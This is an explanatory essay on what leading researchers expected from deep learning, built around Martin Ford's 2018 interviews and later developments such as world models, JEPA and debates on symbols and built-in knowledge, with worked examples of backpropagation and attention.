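# What leading AI researchers expect from deep learning

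## How deep learning works and how researchers' views of it were collected

Deep learning is a kind of machine learning, in which a computer learns a task from examples instead of following steps written by a programmer. It uses artificial neural networks with many layers and has driven most of the progress in artificial intelligence (AI) since the 2010s. Researchers built simple neural networks in the 1950s, but most of the field had given up on them by the end of the 1960s. Interest revived in the 1980s, faded in the 1990s and returned strongly after 2012. A small group, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, kept working on neural networks while interest was low.

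Researchers disagree about how far deep learning can go. Some expect it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person across intellectual tasks. Others think it will need to be combined with quite different methods. *Architects of Intelligence* (Packt Publishing, 2018), one of the fullest records of this disagreement, collects the writer Martin Ford's interviews with 23 prominent people in the field. Their arguments depend on how these systems learn, so this section explains that first.

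### Layers and weights

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". It consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies the value from each unit below it by the strength, or weight, of the connection between them, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In a review of the field for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) reported that the most popular function at the time was f(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's graph has to bend somewhere, as this one does at zero, because otherwise a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not.

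The same review uses photographs of a Samoyed, a white dog, to show why layers are useful. Two photographs of a Samoyed in different poses may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose, against similar backgrounds, may look almost identical. To tell the animals apart, a system has to ignore the large differences in pose and background and detect the small differences between dog and wolf. In a trained image network, the first layer typically responds to edges, the second to arrangements of edges, and the third to larger combinations that correspond to parts of objects. Engineers used to design such features by hand, but a deep learning network learns them during training.

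Everything a network has learned is stored in its weights, and the number of weights has grown enormously. *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), the Nobel Prize's popular account of the work that won Hinton and John Hopfield the physics prize, discusses a network that Hopfield described in 1982, which had 30 nodes, 435 connections and fewer than 500 adjustable numbers in all. By 2015 a typical deep-learning system might have hundreds of millions of weights, and the language models of 2024 could have more than a trillion.

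### How backpropagation adjusts the weights

A network can have a trillion weights, too many to set by hand. When Ford asked Hinton about backpropagation, the standard method for setting them, Hinton first described an inefficient alternative. You start with random weights, change one slightly, and test the network on some examples. You keep the change if the results improve, undo it if they get worse, and go on to the next weight. This works, but you have to run new tests for every weight, many times over. Backpropagation instead computes, for all the weights at once, how a small change to each would affect the results. Hinton said this makes it a billion times faster in a network with a billion weights.

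Suppose a toy network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. If the input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 3, the hidden unit has the value 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the output is 1 × 3 = 3. A common measure of error is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, or target: E = ½(output − target)². If the target is 1, the error is ½(3 − 1)² = 2.

The next step is to work backwards from the error to each weight. The error changes with the output at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2. The output changes with the second weight at a rate equal to the hidden value, 1, so the error changes with the second weight at a rate of 2 × 1 = 2. For the first weight, the output's rate of 2 is multiplied by the second weight (2 × 3 = 6) and then by the input (6 × 2 = 12). These two rates, 2 and 12, make up the gradient, which measures how fast the error rises as each weight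 increases. Training therefore moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction. With a step of one hundredth of the gradient, the second weight becomes 2.98 and the first becomes 0.38, the output falls to about 2.26, and the error drops from 2 to about 0.8.

That is the chain rule from school calculus, applied one layer at a time. In practice, the computer averages the gradient over a small batch of examples, adjusts all the weights, and repeats this with new batches until the average error stops falling. Researchers then measure the network on a test set of examples not used in training, because a network that had only memorized its training examples would be of little use.

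### Three kinds of training

Backpropagation needs an error to work back from, and the kinds of training differ mainly in where that error comes from.

In supervised learning, a network learns from examples that people have labeled with the right answers. To train a network to read scans, for example, a hospital collects a great many images, each labeled "cancer" or "no cancer", and training pushes the network's output towards the label. In 2018, Ford estimated that perhaps 95 percent of practical applications used this method. Its weak point is that people have to make the labels.

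In self-supervised learning, the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, a network can be trained to predict the hidden last word of "She put the kettle on to make some tea". Any book or web page can therefore serve as training material without labels. Bengio had trained networks to predict the next word from a few words of context long before 2018. LeCun, who used the term "self-supervised" with Ford, wanted something broader, a machine that would learn how the physical world works by watching it, as babies do in their first months. He called this the main problem that nobody knew how to solve. Several of the other interviewees used the term "unsupervised learning" for much the same hope.

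Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. A program playing Go, for example, receives a reward if it wins and adjusts its weights to favour the choices that led to the win, so no one has to tell it which moves were good. But LeCun said that to play well, such a program must play more games than all of humanity has played in 3,000 years. A computer can play that many games of Go, but a robot car can't practise that much on a road. He estimated that a person learns to drive in about 15 hours, while a car using the methods of 2018 would have to go off a cliff 10,000 times before it learned.

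### What deep learning could do in 2018, and what has changed

The successes that Ford's interviewees had in mind were recent. In 2009, students of Hinton's showed that deep networks beat existing speech recognition systems, and by 2012 Android phones used the technique. In 2012, two more of his students entered an image recognition contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had organised. Their system had almost half the error rate of the best rivals. Hinton recalled that within two years all the specialists had switched to deep networks. Machine translation had also switched, and AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, had beaten the best human players of Go. But deep learning systems also made odd mistakes. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Ford about a Google captioning system that mistook a parking sign covered in stickers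 for a refrigerator full of food and drinks.

By late 2026, debate about deep learning typically concerns large language models. These are very large networks that first learn to predict text (pretraining) and are then trained further, partly by reinforcement, to follow instructions and solve problems. A single model can translate, write programs, answer questions about a picture and hold a conversation. In 2018 engineers would have needed a separate system for each job, and might not have been able to build some of them. Language abilities have improved the most. Barbara Grosz, who had worked on computer dialogue since the 1970s, said in 2018 that dialogue systems "essentially don't work"; six years later, the Nobel Prize account included "reasonable conversations" with computers among the things many people had experienced. The main training method has changed since the interviews, so a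 criticism that was fair of models trained on labelled images may not apply to a model pretrained on text.

### How Ford made his book

Ford writes about technology and employment and is not an AI researcher. An editor at Packt suggested the project to him in late 2017, and he held the conversations between February and August 2018, nearly all of them lasting an hour or more. Packt Publishing transcribed and edited the recordings, then sent each interviewee the text to revise and expand if they wished. Ford took this as a reason to trust the result, and it is one if the aim is to know what the interviewees were prepared to stand by. The text is a less reliable record of what they originally said, because an interviewee who regretted a rash forecast could have removed it without readers knowing.

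Ford admitted that his choice of names was subjective, but he was confident that anyone who knew the field well would choose mostly the same people. Even if he was right, the list would still be slanted, because well-known AI researchers are concentrated in a few places. Seven of the 23 had past or present ties to Google or its parent company. Nineteen worked in the United States, though more than half of those were born elsewhere, and the other four worked in Canada and Britain. None were based in China, although Ford named the Chinese firms Baidu and Tencent among the heavy investors in deep learning. About a quarter of the interviewees were women, a higher share than in the field at large.

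Ford sorted the group very roughly by attitude to deep learning. On one side he put the three pioneers (Hinton, LeCun and Bengio) and four others at the forefront of the technology: Li, Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. The rest were mostly "deep learning agnostics, or perhaps even critics", who would acknowledge its achievements but regard it as one tool among several. Among these he named Grosz and David Ferrucci, who worked on language; Marcus and Joshua Tenenbaum, who studied human thinking; and Oren Etzioni, Stuart Russell, Daphne Koller and Judea Pearl, who were generalists or worked with probability. The group also included roboticists, a philosopher and the chairman of a consultancy's research institute.

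The line reflects what people worked on more than what they predicted. Bengio, a pioneer by any definition, told Ford that deep learning as it stood was not enough to reach AGI. Li did not think deep learning was the answer to everything, "not by a huge margin".

### The recurring complaints

According to TechTalks' review of the book *Architects of Intelligence*, the same difficulties come up in many of the interviews: the systems depend too heavily on data, work only in narrow domains, and have a limited grasp of what language means.

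Bengio said that people had to supply correct answers, possibly hundreds of millions of them, before a machine could learn. Marcus, who had founded a machine-learning company, called deep learning "incredibly greedy". He thought its need for data was tolerable in an artificial world such as Go but a serious handicap where examples are expensive or hard to get.

Li considered recognising patterns in labelled data a "very narrow sliver" of what human intelligence does. As a contrast, she described watching on a baby monitor as her two-year-old daughter worked out how to escape from her crib, starting with a sleeping bag that Li had altered so that the child could not open it. Li had seen no machine combine planning, persistence and physical skill in this way.

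Grosz's example for language was the phone assistant. It would name a hospital when asked for the nearest emergency room, but when asked where to get a sprained ankle treated, it was likely to bring up a web page on treating sprained ankles. Someone who says "the printer is broken" wants it fixed, and in her view a system that works from patterns in sentences does not capture that purpose.

Two of these four critics come from Ford's first group and two from his second. In 2018 the two groups largely agreed on deep learning's faults but disagreed about how to fix them.

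### What interviews and surveys can each show

Later collections of interviews include *The Scaling Era* (Patel and Leech, 2025), which excerpts Dwarkesh Patel's podcast conversations with about eighteen guests, including Hassabis and several other company founders. *Between Hype and History* (2026), a review essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that oral history has traditionally recorded people outside positions of power, whereas this book records those at the centre. Such people know what their laboratories are doing, but they also have money and reputation at stake.

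The research project AI Impacts surveys researchers by sending a questionnaire to those who have published at the main machine-learning conferences. In a standing panel, the same experts answer questions repeatedly, so a shift in the answers suggests that experts changed their minds and not merely that different people replied.

An interview can bring out the reasoning behind an answer, and qualifications that a questionnaire would miss. When Ford asked Bengio whether neural networks were really the way forward, Bengio said yes, but a few sentences later he said they would not be enough for AGI. A tick-box survey would have recorded only half of that answer. Follow-up questions also help. Ford suggested to both Li and LeCun that a child needs only one or two examples to learn what a cat is, while a machine needs vast numbers. Li agreed at once. LeCun said "yes and no", and explained that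 a network already trained on many kinds of image needs only a few pictures of cats to add the category, but lacks the background knowledge that a baby has built up beforehand.

The same exchange shows a weakness of the method. Ford's question contained its own answer, so Li's ready agreement is weaker evidence than an opinion she had volunteered. He asked everyone about jobs, the path to AGI and the risks of AI, and Raschka (2020), in *Book Review*, noticed that the same closing questions recurred in each conversation. But most of the wording varied with the guest, and so did the meaning of the terms. Arena Magazine's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence* highlights a warning, in a footnote in *The Scaling Era*, that every interviewee there defines AGI differently.

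Interviews are nearly useless for measuring how common a view is. Ford chose his 23 interviewees for their prominence, so even if 15 of them held some opinion, that would not show whether most researchers held it. In a survey, hundreds or thousands of people receive the same question with the same definition. Many of them are people no journalist would think of calling, and they can be promised anonymity. Ford had to offer anonymity too, and of the 18 people who gave him a date for human-level AI, only two let him print their names beside it. Surveys have their own weaknesses. People who do not reply may think differently from those who do, and respondents can read the same definition in different ways, with nobody there to ask what they meant.

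## The view that neural networks will suffice once they learn in new ways

In interviews published by Packt Publishing in 2018, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis each told Martin Ford that something important was missing from deep learning, and none of them thought the existing methods would reach AGI. They expected to provide what was missing with neural networks built or trained differently. Other researchers wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, the older approach in which a program manipulates explicit symbols according to rules.

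### Hinton's case against hybrids

Hinton believed that the mind takes in symbols and produces symbols but uses large vectors in between, meaning long lists of numbers that record the activity of many brain cells at once. He thought symbolic AI had the wrong picture of the mind. Symbolic AI grew out of logic, where you apply rules to one string of symbols to get another, and its supporters assumed that because symbols go in and come out, everything in between must be symbols too.

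One of Hinton's early results shows what he meant. In the 1980s he gave a small network facts about a family, such as that Charlotte's mother is Victoria and her father is James. A symbolic program could use rules about families to infer that Victoria and James are married, but Hinton's network had no such rules. It turned each name into a set of numbers, and training adjusted these numbers until they captured useful features of the person. The features of "Charlotte" and "mother" together then produced the features of "Victoria". Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the work in *Nature* in 1986. They had trained the network on 100 of 104 family facts, and it got the other four right. Four facts are a very small test, but the network had also learned to represent each person's generation, a useful feature that nobody had specified.

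Ford asked whether a hybrid of deep learning and traditional methods might do better. Hinton replied by describing an imaginary car manufacturer that is attached to petrol engines but has to admit that electric motors are improving, so it announces a hybrid in which an electric motor injects the petrol into the engine. Hinton thought people in conventional AI were doing much the same when they wanted deep learning as a "low-level servant" to their symbolic reasoning.

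A reader commenting on TechTalks' review of the book cited the Prius as an objection to Hinton's car analogy. Another, who took no side, replied that Hinton meant all-electric cars are rapidly replacing hybrids. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a fairer test than cars, and it is some evidence against Hinton's view. Its networks suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, while a conventional search procedure works through the possible continuations. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis names it as an example of a hybrid system. In 2017 DeepMind reported that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone, a gap at which the weaker player should win about one game in 200,000.

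Hinton could still be right about intelligence in general, because Go has exact rules that a search can follow and most of life doesn't. He accepted that networks were poor at reasoning and expected them to become good at many other things first. He argued that reasoning was a bad place to start because evolution produced it late, on top of machinery for perception and movement.

### Bengio on causes and deliberate thought

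Bengio's main complaint was that networks learned the statistics of their data but little about what causes what. Suppose a network learns from weather records that rain tends to follow a fall in the barometer. If somebody pushes the needle down by hand, the network will still forecast rain, because nothing in the records distinguishes this from a fall caused by the weather. People cope better with unfamiliar situations. Bengio pointed out that someone who has never had a car accident can imagine one and work out what to do.

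A learner that can move a barometer's needle itself, and see that no rain follows, can find out that the needle doesn't cause rain. This is partly why Bengio put his hopes in programs that act in virtual worlds. He also wanted them to learn easy things before hard ones, as children do at school.

The other missing part was what psychologists call System 2, the slow, deliberate thinking that people use for a long calculation or a plan. Classical AI researchers had worked on reasoning and planning for decades. Bengio thought these were good problems, and he wanted to solve them with building blocks from deep learning. When Ford asked if this meant a hybrid system, Bengio said it didn't.

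Ford then pressed Bengio on whether learning could do everything, arguing that a newborn baby recognises faces, so there must be more in its head than raw neurons working on pixels. "You're wrong!" Bengio replied. He said the baby does use raw neurons working on pixels, but with an architecture that picks out something circular with two dots inside it. He readily agreed that this structure exists before birth. In his view, researchers play the role of evolution when they choose a network's architecture and training procedure. They build in broad assumptions about the world and let the network learn the facts.

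One of his examples was attention, a mechanism that lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter at a given moment. To process "it" in the sentence "The cup would not fit in the box because it was too big," the network computes a score for each of the other words, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the words' vectors in those proportions. The usual formula raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If "cup" and "box" were the only words scored, at 2 and 0, "cup" would get a share of e² ÷ (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and "box" about 0.12. The network learns how to compute the scores during training, without being told anything about pronouns.

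Bengio's laboratory introduced attention into machine translation in 2014. Three years later, researchers at Google built the transformer, which relies on attention throughout and became the basis of most large language models. This is good evidence for Bengio's view of structure, since a general change to network architecture improved language processing more than decades of hand-written grammar rules had. It is much weaker evidence that networks will come to understand causes through similar changes.

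### LeCun, Hassabis and the disagreements among the four

LeCun thought the missing part was the background knowledge that babies pick up by watching. In their first months they learn that the world has three dimensions, that objects still exist when hidden, and that things fall. They learn most of this before anyone can tell them "this is a cat". He expected common sense to emerge from enough knowledge of this kind.

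LeCun didn't think language was central to intelligence. He told Ford that orangutans are almost as smart as people, have very good models of the world and can build tools, all without language. He said his colleagues who worked on language disagreed "vehemently". Orangutans are evidence that a lot of intelligence can exist without words, but not that a machine which starts with words will be unable to acquire the rest. LeCun's position has depended on that second claim since language models came to dominate the field.

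Hassabis put more weight on learning from rewards, or reinforcement learning. The brain similarly predicts how much reward is coming, and cells that release the chemical dopamine signal the difference between the prediction and the actual reward. Hassabis argued that since the brain is the only known example of general intelligence, reinforcement learning must be able to lead to it, and "seems" to be sufficient once researchers scale it up enough. He also used the brain to judge when to be patient. If a method fails for two years, a team normally can't know whether to give up, but it can be more confident about continuing if the method already works in nature.

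Ford objected that a small child mostly wanders about without any goal. Hassabis replied that the brain finds new information rewarding in itself, so play may also be learning from reward. LeCun took nearly the opposite view, arguing that someone learning to drive learns little from reward because they already know what will happen if the car goes over a cliff. But Hassabis agreed that learning without labels would also be needed. His list of missing abilities overlapped with Bengio's and included abstract concepts, applying knowledge from one field in another, a better understanding of language, and using the new techniques to do what old symbolic systems did.

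Hinton and Hassabis disagreed about what advanced AI would look like. Hinton didn't expect anything like Commander Data, the *Star Trek* android who can do any job. He thought neural networks would become much better than people at some things while staying much worse at others. He also expected advanced AI to consist of communities of systems, because a community can take in far more data than one system. When Ford pointed out that Hassabis believed he could build such a general machine, Hinton said only that they had "different predictions about the future".

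Hinton and Hassabis have each turned out partly right. A single language model now does work that would have needed many separate systems in 2018, which is closer to what Hassabis expected. But in February 2026 Hassabis complained about what he called "jagged intelligence". His example, reported in Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), was that models that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad still make mistakes in elementary mathematics. This is very close to the unevenness Hinton had described.

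### How a machine could plan with a world model

LeCun's proposal is the most detailed of the four. He sketched it for Ford, then set it out at length in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The proposal's central part is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, including the results of the machine's own actions.

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. A network called an encoder turns the camera image into a vector s, which summarises the state of the scene. The world model f takes this state and a possible action a, and predicts the state that would follow:

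s′ = f(s, a)

The robot can feed the predicted state back into the model with another action, and repeat this for any number of steps. This lets it test many sequences of actions without moving. It measures how far each predicted outcome is from the goal, carries out the first action of the best sequence, then observes the result and plans again. Engineers have long controlled chemical plants this way, using equations they wrote themselves. LeCun wants the machine to learn f instead, mostly by watching video.

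He also wants it to plan at several levels. Someone travelling from New York to Paris first decides to get to the airport, then to find a taxi, and doesn't work out every muscle movement in advance. The 2022 paper treated this kind of layered planning as an unsolved problem.

Video is hard for neural networks to learn from. If a clip shows a tree in the wind, nobody can predict where each leaf will go. A network that must predict every pixel will waste computation on the leaves, and if it is trained to minimize average error, it will tend to produce a blur, the average of all the ways they might move. LeCun called predicting pixels a false problem in a talk in September 2026, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

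His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The training program takes a clip and hides part of it. An encoder turns the visible part into one vector, s₁, and the hidden part into another, s₂. A second network, the predictor p, then tries to work out s₂ from s₁, and training reduces the squared distance between its guess and the real thing:

error = ‖p(s₁) − s₂‖²

The system never has to reconstruct the missing pixels, so the encoder can ignore details it can't predict, like the leaves, and keep those it can, such as the path of a passing car.

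However, if the encoder gives every clip the same vector, the predictor will always be right and the system will have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to compute s₂ with a copy of the encoder that changes only slowly. In November 2025, Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed another, called LeJEPA. It adds a penalty unless the vectors spread out in a bell-shaped cloud, which identical vectors can't do.

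The best-known test on real robots used V-JEPA 2, a model that Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta published with LeCun in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used under 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it the effects of an arm's movements. It then controlled arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. Given pictures of the goal, it picked up an unfamiliar object and put it in the right place in 65 to 80 percent of attempts, depending on the object. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a rival system that predicted by generating video.

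Those are good results for so little robot data, but the tasks were short, people had to supply the goal pictures, and moving the camera could disrupt the system. In March 2026 Lucas Maes and colleagues, again including LeCun, described LeWorldModel, a JEPA with only about 15 million weights that trains in a few hours on a single graphics chip. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks and did about as well on simple simulated tasks. Nobody has yet shown a JEPA with the everyday knowledge of a one-year-old, which is roughly the standard LeCun set in 2018.

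### Why LeCun still rejects language models

LeCun got part of what he asked for in 2018, because self-supervised learning became the main way to train AI systems. But it succeeded first with text, which he thinks is the wrong material. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) to work on world models. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026), which summarises his interview with the *Financial Times*, reports that staying had become politically difficult. He said that Mark Zuckerberg supported his research, but that the people hired for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory cared only about language models.

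The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes LeCun saying that large language models are becoming "really good at generating code", but he thinks this will not lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that they don't understand the physical world, keep no lasting memory of their experience and only predict likely words.

Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* reports another of LeCun's arguments, that a language model's mistakes accumulate exponentially because it produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the answer can never get back on course, then an answer of n tokens has a chance of (1 − e)ⁿ of staying on course. With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, that chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about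 37 percent, for a thousand-token answer and less than one in 20,000 for a ten-thousand-token answer.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful, because a model can notice a mistake, go back and try something else. The Olympiad medal is evidence against LeCun here, since the answers are long proofs that a single bad step can ruin. It is much weaker evidence against his point about the physical world, because Olympiad problems and their solutions are all text.

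LeCun now has a company to promote. AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, before it had any commercial software, and it gave no date for its first world model. Pascale Fung, one of its researchers, claimed at a conference in July that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate images, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. A company's claim about its own technology needs independent tests. But AMI's money can't be the source of LeCun's opinion, because he told Ford much the same in 2018, when he worked for Facebook. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he was still calling language models a dead end in the summer of 2026.

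### Hassabis's answer to LeCun

Hassabis agrees with much of LeCun's list but rejects his conclusion. In the January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, he said that "one or two more big breakthroughs" were probably necessary for AGI. He was sure that large pretrained models would be a key component of the final system, but considered it an open question whether they would be the only one.

Hassabis gave most attention to continual learning. A language model can look something up and use it in a conversation, but its weights don't change after training, so it doesn't retain what it found. Hassabis said nobody had solved this. DeepMind's programs had built on what they had already learned, but only in games, which he admitted are much easier than the real world. He also wanted models to be more selective about what they store, as the brain is, and to plan further ahead. Sharma's *Current AI systems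 lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* reports him saying a month later that models could plan over short periods but not over long ones.

His list also includes world models. DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT gibi büyük dil modelleriyle AGI'a ulaşılabilir mi?* reports him saying that language models don't really understand why A leads to B, and that scientific discovery needs an internal simulator that can run thought experiments. DeepMind has been working on this with Genie 3, which generates interactive 3D scenes from a written description, and SIMA 2, which trains programs to act inside simulated worlds. The same article credits such mixed approaches with a gain of 20 to 30 percent on complex reasoning, but the figure is weak evidence because the article doesn't name the test.

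Hassabis is also more open to hybrids than Hinton or Bengio were when they spoke to Ford. He told Kantrowitz that he was very interested in them, as long as the system still learns. If a search procedure or some other hand-built part helps, he will use it. He may just be practical, having had success with both, but it means he no longer fits neatly under the heading "neural networks will suffice".

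In August 2026 he became Alphabet's chief scientist, with a focus on AGI, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running Google DeepMind, according to Rediff's *Alphabet Realigns AI Leadership To Accelerate AGI Development* (2026). By October he expected AGI sooner than he had at the start of the year. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes this partly to progress with agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It also reports that in April he thought continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning were still missing.

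### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Hinton had long assumed that neural networks would improve as they became more like brains. In the spring of 2023 he decided that they might already have a better way of learning than brains do. He explained in several interviews that GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, contained far more knowledge than any one person. Yet he estimated that the largest language models had only about a trillion connections, while the brain has about 100 trillion. This suggested to him that backpropagation packs knowledge into connections more efficiently than whatever the brain does.

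His other reason is that digital networks can share what they learn far more quickly than people can. People can't pass on what they know by handing over their connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to teach by example, which is slow. A thousand identical copies of a digital network can each study different material and then average their weight changes, so that every copy learns what all the others have learned. Hinton had told Ford in 2018 that he thought advanced AI would need communities of systems to take in enough data. By 2023 he thought that sharing knowledge in this way gave machines an advantage that people could never match.

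He also became more impressed by their reasoning. In a lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he described a puzzle he had given to GPT-4. The rooms in a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. One puzzle is limited evidence, but in 2018 Hinton had expected networks to take "quite a long time" to reason as well as people.

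Bengio had told Ford that fears of runaway superintelligence were science fiction and didn't fit the way people built AI. ChatGPT changed his mind. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That same month, he and Edward Hu published an essay arguing that language models still lacked System 2 reasoning, but he had changed his estimate of how quickly someone might fill that gap and how bad the consequences could be. LeCun's views have changed much less. He told *Fortune* that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, October 2026).

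Bengio and Hu proposed separating two jobs that a language model does together. A world model would hold knowledge about how things work, and an inference machine would use that knowledge to answer questions. The two might need different treatment, as in Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network and a lot of practice. With enough computing power, the inference machine could practise on questions generated from the world model, so it wouldn't depend entirely on outside data.

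In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues turned this into a plan for a system they called Scientist AI. Its world model would generate theories to explain observations, and its inference machine would answer questions with probabilities that reflect how uncertain those theories are. Unlike LeCun's design, which exists to choose actions, it would have no goals of its own, although both men want a learned model of the world at the centre. In June 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build Scientist AI.

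He also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025. The paper measures AI against the range of abilities that psychologists test in people. GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, much the same gap that Hassabis described three months later.

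## The view that neural networks must be combined with symbols, causal models or built-in knowledge

Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Hassabis expected neural networks to learn most of what they lacked. Four other researchers in the interviews that Packt Publishing published in 2018 thought some of it would have to come from outside deep learning. Gary Marcus wanted rules that work on symbols and some built-in knowledge. Judea Pearl wanted explicit models of cause and effect, and Joshua Tenenbaum wanted programs that simulate the world. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought that deep learning was a good tool but that it had not solved reasoning or common sense.

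None of the four wanted to abandon neural networks. Even Pearl, whose criticism sounds the harshest, told Ford that neural networks would be essential components of a larger system. But the four disagreed about what was missing, and some of their arguments have held up better than others.

### Marcus on rules and unfamiliar cases

Marcus trained as a cognitive scientist, and his argument began with how children learn the past tense. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland showed that a small neural network could learn English past-tense forms from examples, without being given a rule. It made mistakes such as "goed" and "breaked", as children do.

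Marcus, then a graduate student working with Steven Pinker, checked whether children make these mistakes in the same way. He used a computer to analyse about 11,000 utterances in which children used past-tense verbs, and plotted when the errors occurred and on which verbs. In 1992 he, Pinker and four colleagues reported that the errors were rare, at about 2.5 percent of irregular past-tense forms for the typical child. The errors didn't become more common as children learned more regular verbs, whereas a sudden influx of regular verbs had caused them in the 1986 network.

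Marcus and Pinker proposed that children form the past tense using a memory and a rule. The memory works by similarity, like a neural network, so knowing "sing" and "sang" helps with "ring" and "rang". The rule adds -ed to everything else and doesn't need a similar example. Someone who has never heard the verb "to rouge" can still say that Diane rouged her face. The early networks had trouble with such cases, and one gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

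Later networks are much better at verbs. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell reported that a network of the kind then used for translation learned the past tense almost perfectly and no longer produced such nonsense. A year later Maria Corkery and colleagues found that its answers for made-up verbs varied between training runs and matched people's poorly. The past tense is therefore no longer good evidence that networks can't learn a regular pattern, though they may not learn it as children do.

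Marcus's experiment with babies is harder to explain by similarity. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of artificial sentences such as "la ta ta" and "ga na na", which follow the pattern A-B-B. They then played new syllables in the same pattern ("wo fe fe") or a different one ("wo fe wo"). The babies looked longer when the pattern changed. Because the syllables were new, the babies couldn't rely on familiar sounds and had to notice that the second and third syllables matched, whatever those syllables were.

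Marcus concluded that babies can use variables, placeholders like A and B that can stand for anything. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman replied with a network that also told the patterns apart, after they trained it to judge whether each syllable matched the one before. Marcus objected that this training signal already contained the rule. He had a point, but his experiment shows only that babies noticed a change, and sensitivity to repetition might be enough for that.

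In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten weaknesses of the technology and traced many of them to this problem with unfamiliar cases. His simplest illustration was a 1997 test in which he trained networks to return whatever number they received, so that 12 gives 12. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input and one output for each digit, and trained the networks only on even numbers. They could copy even numbers, including some that were not in the training data, but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, a network would return 14.

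The network made this mistake because backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the value that arrives through it. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input was 0 throughout training, and the weights leading from it never changed. The network also learned to always give 0 as its last output. When it was given 15 (1111 in binary), it copied the first three digits and ended with a 0, giving 1110, or 14. It had learned each digit separately, so what it learned about copying the first three did not apply to the fourth.

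An engineer can fix this by making the network use the same weights for every digit. LeCun's convolutional networks similarly reuse one set of weights across a whole image, so a network that can detect a circle in one corner can detect it in the others. But the engineer has to know in advance that all the digits, or all parts of the image, should be treated alike, and builds that knowledge about the task into the network before training starts.

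Some of Marcus's criticisms have not held up. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstract idea from a verbal definition. His example was "schmister", meaning a sister aged between 10 and 21, a word people can use as soon as they hear it explained. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence when given its definition.

### How much to build in

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, put the question of built-in knowledge as a formula:

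cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing information, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. Marcus thought that AI researchers kept a, r and k too low for no good reason. A baby ibex can scramble down a mountainside within days of birth, and it can't have learned this by trial and error, because a serious mistake would have killed it.

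He proposed building in ten things. Several concern symbols: structured representations like those of algebra, operations on variables, and the distinction between a particular bottle and bottles in general. Others concern the physical world, including ways to represent objects, what they can be used for, and sets, places and paths. These also include the assumptions that objects move along connected paths and stay the same when they change position. The last two were causality and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. He later said he should have included time.

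In a debate at New York University in October 2017, LeCun said that none of the ten mechanisms Marcus proposed had to be innate. Marcus pointed out that LeCun had concluded in 1989 that networks generalise better when designers build in more knowledge of the task. LeCun's position is less contradictory than it looks, because reusing weights across an image, as his 1989 networks did, assumes much less than a built-in concept of an object.

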